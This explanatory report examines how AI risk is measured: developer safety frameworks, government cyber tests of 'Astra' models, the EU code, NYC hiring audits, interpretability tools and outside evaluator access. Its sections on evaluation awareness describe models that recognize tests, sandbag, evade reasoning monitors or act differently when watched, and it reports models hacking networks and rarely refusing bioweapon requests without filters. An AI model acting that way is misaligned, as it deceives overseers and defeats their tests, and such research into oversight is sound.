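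Nobody could verify a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by testing alone, since the 3/n rule would require three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A language model has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and a second copy is a poor backup because it will tend to make the same mistakes. Aviation has a similar problem with ordinary software. Its main software standard, DO-178C, requires more thorough development and checking for software whose failure would be more severe, instead of assigning the software a failure rate.

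Organizations mostly describe risk levels in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not detected is "very unlikely". Misalignment here means that a model's aims differ dangerously from those its developer intended. The report supports this claim with four arguments, each of which concludes that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Readers cannot check how these combine without knowing what probabilities the words stand for and how much the arguments overlap. Anthropic also raised its rating for another category of risk from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Readers can tell from the change that the company is more worried, but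 not how much its estimate rose.

Verbal ratings avoid false precision. A figure of one in 10,000 for hidden misalignment would look like an engineer's calculation without the failure data to support it. But a tolerance expressed only in words is hard for anyone outside the company to enforce.

Developers do use some numerical thresholds, though usually for a model's capabilities rather than for how often harm will follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated AI research. It is met if a model replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within five times the competitive level, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power, doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, equivalent to an 81-fold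 increase.

### Three developers and the risk of cyberattacks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further protection, but the frameworks treat the risk of cyberattacks quite differently.

| Developer | What it assesses | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model's hacking ability, and how well its safeguards hold | "High" and "Critical" capability levels | At High, no release until safeguards are sufficient; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
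| Google DeepMind | Results of "early warning" tests, with expert judgment | An alert threshold set below a "Critical Capability Level" | A response plan, and a finding of acceptable risk before external release |
| Anthropic | The request and the user's credentials | Acceptance into one of three access tiers | Most cyber work blocked for general users, less for vetted professionals |

OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to "sufficiently" minimize the associated risks, which is a vague standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from 2025, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment"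 because its sections on safeguards do not specify a level of assurance.

Later results illustrate the complaint. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model was Critical, and on September 1 it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but without a required level, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether 91.5% is enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within eight tries. OpenAI has other defenses, including monitoring and stricter limits on accounts it considers risky, so the refusal rate alone does not show whether its safeguards are sufficient.

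Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. Its alert thresholds are meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If it judges the model still distant and the risk acceptable, it may adjust the threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but it also allows the company to move a threshold that one of its models has just crossed.

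Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, calls the April 2026 version of the framework an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

The frameworks also differ on models that stay inside the company. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at its Critical level, whether or not it plans to release them. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, Google DeepMind requires protection against theft of the model, but only external release requires a prior finding that deployment safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Two equally capable models could therefore face different requirements while still in testing.

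Anthropic's policy includes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. Its public controls on cyber misuse depend largely on who the user is. Its generally available models block most cyber work, but security professionals can apply for three tiers of access with less blocking (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

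Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong argument for safety instead, and recognizes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

### What a British test adds to OpenAI's rating

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested two versions of Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both versions broke into the network in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI concludes that AI models' hacking ability has advanced rapidly since April 2026.

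The task fits part of OpenAI's definition of Critical fairly closely. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model started with a network connection but no login details, and its only instruction was to obtain the scrambled password of an administrator in the research division. The models analyzed protocols, designed experiments and built their own tools, which is good evidence that they can devise a new attack when given only a goal. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

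*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs of the model. All 12 succeeded, so the model's success rate under those conditions is at least 78% with 95% confidence. The greater uncertainty is how closely the conditions resemble a real attack.

AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. This was the right choice for rating capability, because OpenAI defines Critical by what a model can do, but the result does not show what an ordinary customer could get Astra to do. Other conditions made the attack easier. The network had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to intrusions, and its software lacked the security updates released since September. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, was off for technical reasons, which could matter in a test about obtaining an administrator's password.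 A mistake in the router's settings also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

Zorz also notes that AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. So a skilled attacker using Astra could do more than the test showed, even if Astra alone would do less against a well-defended company.

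A single small network cannot establish that a model can break into "many" critical systems, the other route to the Critical rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used real software and hardware and found less complete success. The model solved 63% of the challenges labeled easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". (That it did better on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the labels are only a rough guide.)

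Both testers found a sharp rise in ability. Whether Astra is Critical depends partly on how secure a target must be to count as "hardened". AISI can use the word for a network that no one is defending, but another tester might not. OpenAI's decision to treat the model as Critical still seems sensible. If the rating is too high, the company pays for some unnecessary safeguards, but a rating that was too low could have had much worse consequences. That difference supports acting well before anyone is certain.

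An organization may also change the threshold itself. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the Critical cyber threshold as one that "sounds extremely high", and Astra met it less than a year and a half later.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU code of practice

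Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms the models could cause. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. The code requires each developer that signs to set and defend its own level of acceptable risk, rather than setting one level for all of them.

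For each systemic risk, the developer defines tiers based on a model's capabilities. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that approach is adequate. It can substitute other criteria for some risks, but not for the four the code names: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer must take steps such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and may go ahead only once the risk is acceptable.

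The criteria must include a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests, later improvements to the model, and the chance that users will get around its safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that a model is too dangerous if it can complete 60% of a set of simulated attacks. If the developer expects better software tools to add 15 percentage points after release, it should act when the model reaches 45%.

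OpenAI (2026) responded in May with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the code and a California law on advanced AI. It has tiers for the same four risks, though the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach. The requirement for an unreached tier could be awkward for any company whose scale ends at a level like Critical, because once a model reaches that level, the company has to define a more severe one.

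The code therefore requires a developer to write down its risk tolerance, which gives regulators something specific to question. But two developers could both comply while using different tiers for cyberattacks, different tests and different safety margins, unless regulators or future technical standards narrow the choice.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's law on AI in hiring and promotion, Local Law 144, does roughly the opposite, fixing the metric but leaving the acceptable level open. The city has enforced the law's requirement for yearly, published audits since July 2023. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with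 the share of each group that scores above the median.

Any two auditors with the same records should get 0.75, which is closer agreement than developers of bias benchmarks for language models have reached. But the law sets no passing score, so the employer can keep using the tool, even though 0.75 would be evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule.

The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, and the auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. It does not cover age or disability. It also does not require the auditor to check whether the tool identifies good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1, so an employer could get an excellent audit result with a tool that is useless for hiring. The audit does not require error rates either, which were the basis of ProPublica's case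 against COMPAS.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to their tools, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because some may have had no such tool and some may have decided that a manager's involvement exempted theirs. Fixing the metric by law makes published results comparable, but those results can't show much if few employers publish any.

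### How practitioners choose

Less evidence exists about how companies choose metrics when no law requires them to. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The practitioners had trouble choosing performance metrics, deciding which groups to examine, and getting data on those groups. They had little contact with the people their systems would affect. Business priorities led teams to favor customers over marginalized groups, and pressure to release products widely also affected their work.

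This differs greatly from NIST's procedure, which ranks harms first and uses that ranking to choose metrics. If a team's data and customers determine what it can measure, it may examine whichever harms are convenient. The study covers only fairness at three companies before chatbots became common, and its interviews cannot show how often each pressure decides the outcome. It is still more informative than published frameworks about what happens inside a team, because a framework describes what a company intends to do.

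### Flattering metrics and the case for flexibility

An organization that sets its own risk tolerance can choose the metric that makes its system look best. The company that sells Y can advertise an accuracy of 95.2%, and the company that sells X can advertise that X catches 95% of cancers. Both claims are true, but a buyer who sees only one could easily choose the wrong system. Either company can answer objections by saying that it chose the metric to match its priorities.

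Defenders of flexibility answer that one threshold cannot fit every use, and the arithmetic supports them. Requiring at least 90% sensitivity of every skin cancer program would ban Y from public screening, where it is the better choice unless one missed cancer is worse than 71 false alarms.

Anthropic's access tiers are another example. A single threshold for all users would either hamper security professionals or help attackers. If helping one attacker is as bad as wrongly blocking 99 ordinary users, the cost rule is to block any request with more than a 1% chance of being malicious. If wrongly blocking a professional who is defending a hospital's network does ten times as much damage as blocking an ordinary user, the threshold for professionals rises to 10/109, or about 9%. These professionals are also less likely to be attackers, since Anthropic has vetted them.

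This argument justifies setting different limits for different uses, but not choosing a limit after seeing the results. If the skin clinic records before testing that a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, it has committed itself to X. If it waits until afterward, it can justify Y by naming any ratio between 0.26 and 6.5. NIST suggests that organizations record the metrics they don't use and have separate teams do the testing. Doing so would make it harder to choose a limit to fit the results, if someone outside the organization can see the record.

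Leading developers revise their limits. Anthropic's August risk report lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, and Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. It publishes the old versions with the changes marked, so critics can at least see what changed. Some revision is unavoidable when nobody knows in advance which tests will be informative, and a ban on changing thresholds would make early mistakes permanent.

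A risk tolerance that depends on competitors is harder to defend. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. It reasons that if they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more adds little risk. That is probably correct for any single release, but as a general rule it lets the least careful developer set the standard, since each company can point to the others. Anthropic no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what competitors do. It makes a related argument, that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Both companies have identified a real problem, but a company's claim that its limits are appropriate is less reassuring when a rival's actions can loosen them.

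Regulators could preserve most of the flexibility by fixing the relative weight of errors instead of the threshold. If every provider had to treat a missed melanoma as being as bad as 50 false alarms, the specialist clinic would have to choose X and the public screening program would have to choose Y. Their thresholds would differ because their patients differ, and neither could give misses less weight to make a favored product look better. People would still disagree about whether 50 is the right number, but patients could join that argument before anyone had seen the test results.

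## How lack of transparency limits what can be measured

Outsiders can rely on a skin clinic's verdict on a program only if they can see the limits the clinic set before testing, the test conditions and the answers. Often they can see none of these. NIST attributes inscrutability to opaque workings, missing documentation and inherent uncertainty. A developer could solve the documentation problem by publishing everything it knows, but it would still not fully understand how its model works, and the model could still give different answers to the same question.

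### Opaque workings

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to. Developers instead build a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs improve, and the rules it ends up following are not written down anywhere. If a bank's ordinary software blocks transfers above $10,000, an auditor can learn this from the relevant line of code without testing a transfer, but a language model has no such line to read.

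The auditor can still give the model inputs and examine its outputs, which is called black-box testing, but there are too many possible inputs to try them all. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different 20-word sequences, and even the small share that make sense are too many to test. The auditor can use a random sample of real requests to estimate the average failure rate, as the 3/n rule does, but can't establish from it how the model will handle a particular request outside the sample or a type of request that the sample lacks.

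*The limits of black box evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical model that can detect whether an input belongs to the evaluation set. The model passes evaluation inputs to a component that produces harmless answers, and uses its full abilities on everything else. Its test results would be identical to those of a model that lacks the dangerous ability being tested. The post concludes that, without further assumptions, such a test does not show how a model behaves on inputs outside the evaluation set.

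Every test relies on assumptions. A crash test result applies to the car in the showroom only if the factory built both cars the same way. For AI, evaluators usually assume that a model treats similar inputs similarly. This is fairly safe for a program that sorts photographs of moles and cannot detect that it is being tested, but much less safe for a model that can distinguish a test from real use.

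When evaluators can't see how a program works, they also can't tell why it does well on a test. Suppose dermatologists tend to put a ruler beside a mole when they are worried about it. A program trained on their photographs could learn to flag rulers and would do well on test photographs from the same doctors. A clinic using the program would discover the problem only when patients began sending in pictures without rulers. An engineer who could see what the program was responding to might discover it earlier.

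### Reading a model's internals

Someone who can only send queries to a language model cannot read or change its activations, the long lists of numbers that represent information while the model processes text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean. One simple tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labeled examples, such as true and false statements. A probe finds correlations, so if all the false statements came from novels, it might detect fiction instead of falsehood. Researchers can then change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes, which is better evidence that the model uses the information.

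A newer tool translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the activation's information. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used the tool when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and other methods supported this finding.

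The method is limited as a measuring instrument because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward accurate reconstruction, and nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. A description could therefore include a false detail and still help the second copy rebuild the numbers. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training on all three models they studied. They also tried the tool on a model deliberately trained to be misaligned, and AI agents that used it investigated that model more successfully than agents using the comparison methods. Planted flaws are useful for such tests because the right answer is known, but flaws that arise by accident may look different inside the model.

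In Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, Anthropic's interpretability team explains that it used to focus on understanding a model's mechanisms completely but now favors research that could help safety work immediately or within 18 months. A complete account has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text looks more tractable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

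One reason for Anthropic's shift is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in the future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have done things their developers did not want, including attacking real computer systems, and investigating these actions often depends on knowing what the model represented internally when it acted.

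Anthropic already bases production monitors on tools that translate activations, but Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be a primary line of defense. That seems right for rare problems, even if the tools improve a good deal. If a monitor had a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, and one conversation in 1,000 involved hidden misbehavior, only about 9% of its alarms would be real. That would be good enough for choosing which conversations an investigator reads, but not for concluding that a particular conversation was harmful. A lack of alarms would also not prove that a model has no hidden aims.

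### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, threatens the construct validity of AI tests. Evaluators want to measure how a model behaves in use, but they may be measuring how it behaves when it detects a test.

A simple model shows how large the error could be. Let f be the failure rate when the model does not think it is being tested, and assume it never fails when it does. Let a be the share of test cases that it recognizes as tests, and b the share of real cases that it mistakes for tests. Then

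Failure rate on the test = f × (1 − a)

Failure rate in use = f × (1 − b)

If f is 5%, a is 90% and b is 10%, the test gives a failure rate of 0.5%, but the rate in use is 4.5%, nine times as high. An evaluator who sees only the test result can't tell this model from one that fails 0.5% of the time in both testing and use.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one item from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would identify the test 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.83), and people would do so 92% of the time. Both the models and the people recognized tests of agents more easily than tests in ordinary chat.

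Those models are now old, and the study relied on asking them directly whether they were being tested. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and recognizing a test may not change its behavior. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how recognition affects behavior. Researchers can estimate this effect by making the same test more or less realistic and comparing the results, or by changing the activations associated with being tested.

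More recent evidence suggests that the problem is growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the newsletter review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Most of its alignment results were similar to the earlier model's.

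Similar scores from two versions of a model are less reassuring if the newer version recognizes more tests. In the simple model above, suppose both versions fail 0.5% of test cases. If the first recognizes 80% of the cases as tests, its failure rate when it does not suspect a test is 2.5%. If the second recognizes 90%, its rate is 5%. These invented numbers show why Mowshowitz reads similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. An increase between two versions is not enough to support his further claim that it is safe to assume future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course.

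Evaluators may also undercount how often a model is aware that it might be in a test. If they count only the transcripts in which the model writes this down, they miss the cases in which it is aware but doesn't write it, as sometimes happened with Claude Opus 4.6, so their count is closer to a minimum.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, points out that if a model deliberately underperforms on a test and nobody notices, the developer could release it with weaker safeguards, less monitoring and fewer access restrictions than its real abilities call for. Apollo Research (2026) worries about a model that can both recognize when it is being tested and deceive, since it could look harmless in testing and act differently afterward. Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internals. Apollo tests models for developers and would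 benefit from that access, but its argument holds up, because evaluators need other evidence when outputs alone cannot distinguish good behavior from good behavior under observation.

### What a buyer does not know

When a developer doesn't explain how it calculated an error rate, buyers can't tell how many of the system's outputs will contain errors. Suppose a hospital buys a language model to summarize patient records, and the developer advertises an error rate of 1.5% without saying how it was calculated. The figure could be the share of summaries that contain an error. If it is instead the share of sentences that are wrong, and each summary has 20 sentences with independent errors, then 26% of summaries contain at least one error.

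People who read a published score may not know the test conditions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that prompt formats, settings and context are part of what an evaluation measures. A developer might give the model three attempts at each task and count the task as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, the published score will be about 94%, while a user who asks once will get a good answer 60% of the time.

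The hospital also doesn't know what data the model was trained on. If it tests the model on published case reports, the model may have seen them in training, and the score would then be a poor measure of how well it handles new patients' records. If the training data included few children, the model could be worse at summarizing their records. A developer who knew this could warn the hospital, which would then test children's records separately. Without the warning, the hospital has to guess which groups to check, and each group needs its own sample.

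The hospital's own measurements can also go out of date without its knowledge. Suppose it finds an error rate of 2%, then checks 100 summaries a month and investigates if five or more contain errors. While the error rate stays at 2%, this rule will raise a false alarm in about 5% of months. Then the developer updates the model and the error rate doubles to 4%. Each monthly check has only a 37% chance of triggering an investigation, so the hospital would take nearly three months on average to find out. If the developer had announced the date of the update, the hospital could have retested the model that week on a much larger sample.

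The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their AI models. For the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each, covering how each company built its main model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

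The 18-point drop may partly reflect the researchers' changes to some of the indicators and their addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The differences between companies are more informative because all the companies were scored on the same indicators. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose this much and still sell AI, although developers of the most capable models may have more to lose by doing so.

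The index measures disclosure, not quality, so a developer gets the same point for publishing a terrible safety result as for publishing an excellent one. Like any composite, the total score doesn't show which points are missing. The hospital would care a great deal about test conditions and update notices and very little about computing power, so it should look at the individual indicators before the total.

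### Averages that nobody can check

Even a developer who explains its metric usually publishes only an average. Suppose the hospital's supplier reports that its model scored 88% on a medical test of 1,000 questions, 200 of them about medicines. The model got 120 questions wrong, but the hospital can't tell from the average how many of those were about medicines. The model's score on the medicine questions could be anywhere from 40%, if all 120 were about medicines, to 100%, if none were.

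An average also hides mistakes in how the developer produced it. Suppose the model failed to respond to 50 of 1,000 questions, and the developer's program dropped them instead of marking them wrong. If the model answered 836 of the remaining 950 correctly, it would get 88% when it should have got 83.6%. Readers couldn't detect this error from the published score, but they could find it quickly by counting the individual answers if the developer released them.

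*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a proposal from April 2026, calls for developers and researchers to routinely publish question-by-question results. A release would include the content of each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Every benchmark run already produces this information, so the extra work is mainly storing it and putting it into a common format. The proposed format keeps the original question separate from the exact input the model received, because evaluators often reword questions or add instructions.

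The same researchers illustrate the limits of average scores by comparing 66 older models on MMLU with 72 newer models on MMLU-Pro, which was designed to be harder. The newer models still scored markedly higher. This might reflect better models, contamination, or a test that had become too easy, and average scores are not enough to tell which. Answers to individual questions would help, since contamination should raise scores on exposed questions more than on others.

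Publishing can contaminate later models with both the questions and their correct answers. The proposal argues that this risk and the burden of coordination are manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly validated scores, and it calls for release only where law and ethics allow. The contamination objection is weak for benchmarks whose questions are already public, but it is strong for private tests unless the evaluator leaves the questions out of the release.

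OpenEval, the proposal's own collection, covers more than 160,000 questions, but the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Truong and colleagues recommended 60 to 80 models for their method of finding faulty questions, so the method would be unreliable on the datasets with the fewest models. Releasing results from more models would fix this at little expense.

### Uncertainty that disclosure cannot remove

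NIST does not explain what it means by inherent uncertainty, but the randomness in a model's output is one clear example. Suppose the hospital discovers that a penicillin allergy is missing from a summary the model wrote. Staff put the same record through the model 100 times, and the allergy appears every time. They cannot conclude from this that a person deleted it, because a model that omits the allergy once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 90% chance of including it in all 100 summaries. If the developer has updated the model since the original summary, staff are also testing a different version.

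Agents make this worse. An agent makes a series of decisions, uses tools and changes the state of whatever it is working on, rather than producing a single output, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* points out. If an agent takes 20 steps and has three reasonable choices at each, it can follow about 3.5 billion different paths. Evaluators can run the same task a thousand times and still see almost none of them. They can estimate how often the agent finishes the task, because many paths lead to the same outcome. Predicting what it will do on a particular occasion is much harder, and so is reproducing a rare failure to study it.

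If the developer logs the model's version, its settings and each action the agent took, an investigator can later reconstruct what happened. But no amount of documentation will let the hospital predict what the model will write about the next patient, so the hospital should ask for a failure rate with a margin of error.

### Levels of access for outside evaluators

Buyers and the public often depend on outside evaluators, who can learn only what their access allows.

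| Access | What an evaluator can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | Measure how it responds to chosen requests | Whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it |
| Queries with the outer filters off | Measure the model's own abilities and refusals | Whether it behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test |
| The model's internals | Examine and change activations, or train the model further to look for hidden abilities | How the company trained the model and where it uses it |
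| Documents and staff | Check which tests the company ran, when it changed the model and where its safeguards apply | Whether the records match the model's behavior |

A case from November 2026 shows the difference between the first two rows. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organization's tests of several versions of the model with different safeguards. In one test of biological misuse, the model refused every request with the full safeguards on, but an early version rarely refused with the outer filters off. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test without the filters.

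Someone testing only the finished product would have seen 100% refusal both before and after the repair, even though the two versions could differ greatly in risk. If the outer filters miss one harmful request in 100 and the model itself refuses 99% of those, one request in 10,000 succeeds. If the model instead refuses almost none of them, nearly one in 100 succeeds, but a test of 100 requests would still find no failures more than a third of the time.

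Access to a model's internals matters most when an evaluator suspects that its outputs are misleading. Further training can reveal an ability that the model does not display when asked, and its activations can show whether it recognized the test. Even with full access to the internals, an evaluator would need documents or staff to learn that the company had left a worrying test out of the report, or that its monitoring did not cover some internal uses. An evaluator given the access in the table's third row may therefore still need the access in the fourth.

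*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often receive limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term, so a developer could describe a week of queries as appropriate.

Some researchers have no agreement with the developer and use ordinary accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reviews the policies of seven major AI companies and notes that companies can restrict the accounts researchers rely on, and that many block certain requests. A researcher studying harmful answers has to send the kind of request that gets a customer banned, and a study cut short by a ban may never be published.

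### When access fails to produce evidence

Several leading companies have now committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results are useful. Access alone does not guarantee useful evidence. An evaluator might have every document but no time to read them, or might test a version that differs from the one customers get. The developer might choose which questions the evaluator asks, or decide whether the answers are published. Even with full access, an evaluator could use a test with poor construct validity.

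SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how a short access period limits the evidence evaluators can gather. SecureBio got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. It delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. It had enough time to find a serious weakness and check the repair, but would not have had time for a long uplift study, or for repeated rounds of testing if the repair had failed.

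Still, the repair happened because SecureBio could turn off the filters. Evaluators need access to produce this kind of evidence, though access doesn't guarantee that they will. A reader judging an outside evaluation should therefore want to know which versions the evaluators tested, with which safeguards, for how long, and who could veto publication. SecureBio states most of this for its tests. An announcement that "independent experts evaluated the model" includes none of this information and deserves very little weight.

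### Developers' reasons for withholding

Developers have some good reasons to limit access. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government analysis from 2024, warns that outside access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. If someone steals a copy of a model's weights, the developer cannot recover it or make the thief keep the safeguards on. Evaluation data may also include sensitive information about people who never agreed to share it with an auditor.

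According to the analysis, researchers also risk legal claims for violating copyright or a company's terms of service. Some commenters proposed a safe harbor that would protect research into AI risks from such claims. This would place little burden on developers, because they would not have to provide anything they don't already sell.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. If a developer runs an outside test on its own computers, it can see the questions, and the test may be useless for its next model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that a good arrangement has to protect both sides. Sequestered testing protects the questions but requires the developer to trust the host with its model. If evaluators instead send queries through a controlled connection, the model is protected but the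 questions are exposed. NTIA favors such connections as a way to reduce the risk to developers. They work well for queries but are harder to set up for access to the model's internals, since an evaluator who can freely read and alter activations is much closer to having the model itself.

These reasons justify controls on who can see a model's internals, and where, but they justify much less of the secrecy that troubles the hospital. Nobody could steal a model by learning that its error rate applies to sentences, that it had three attempts per question, or what day the developer updated it. Training data is a harder case because its composition can be a commercial advantage, but a developer could still report how many children's records it used without revealing where they came from.

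## Efforts to establish common measurement standards

Two evaluators with full access to the same model can still disagree, because they may run different tests or score them differently. Refrigerator testing avoids this with an agreed definition, reference material, a procedure and a pass mark. Governments, standards bodies and an industry consortium are now trying to supply some of these for AI.

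| Effort | What it standardizes | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Metrology Center | Vocabulary: names and definitions of metrics | Nobody |
| NIST's AI 800-2 | Procedure for running benchmarks | Nobody |
| The International Network's best-practice document | Procedure, for outside evaluators | Nobody |
| European standards under the AI Act | Requirements for accuracy, risk management and other matters | Nobody, but following them brings a legal advantage |
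| MLCommons' AILuminate | Definitions of harm, test data, scoring and grades | Nobody |
| US testing and auditing commitments | Which companies accept tests and audits | Companies that have agreed |

None of these efforts has yet set a level of accuracy or safety that a system must reach before a company can release it. AILuminate's grades come closest, but developers can ignore them.

### NIST's catalog and draft guidance

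The Metrology Center is a public catalog of metrics and tests. Each entry has a short definition, references, and labels showing which characteristics of trustworthiness it concerns. Anyone can propose an entry in about half an hour, and the review is public. NIST states that listing a metric does not mean the agency has endorsed it, validated it or found it suitable.

A shared vocabulary can prevent some misunderstandings. For example, the catalog has two entries called "attack success rate." The privacy metric is the share of test cases in which an attacker correctly identifies a person or a sensitive fact about them. The security metric is the share of hostile inputs that the system misclassifies. A buyer who sees an attack success rate of 2% in a brochure can use the catalog to ask the vendor which metric it means.

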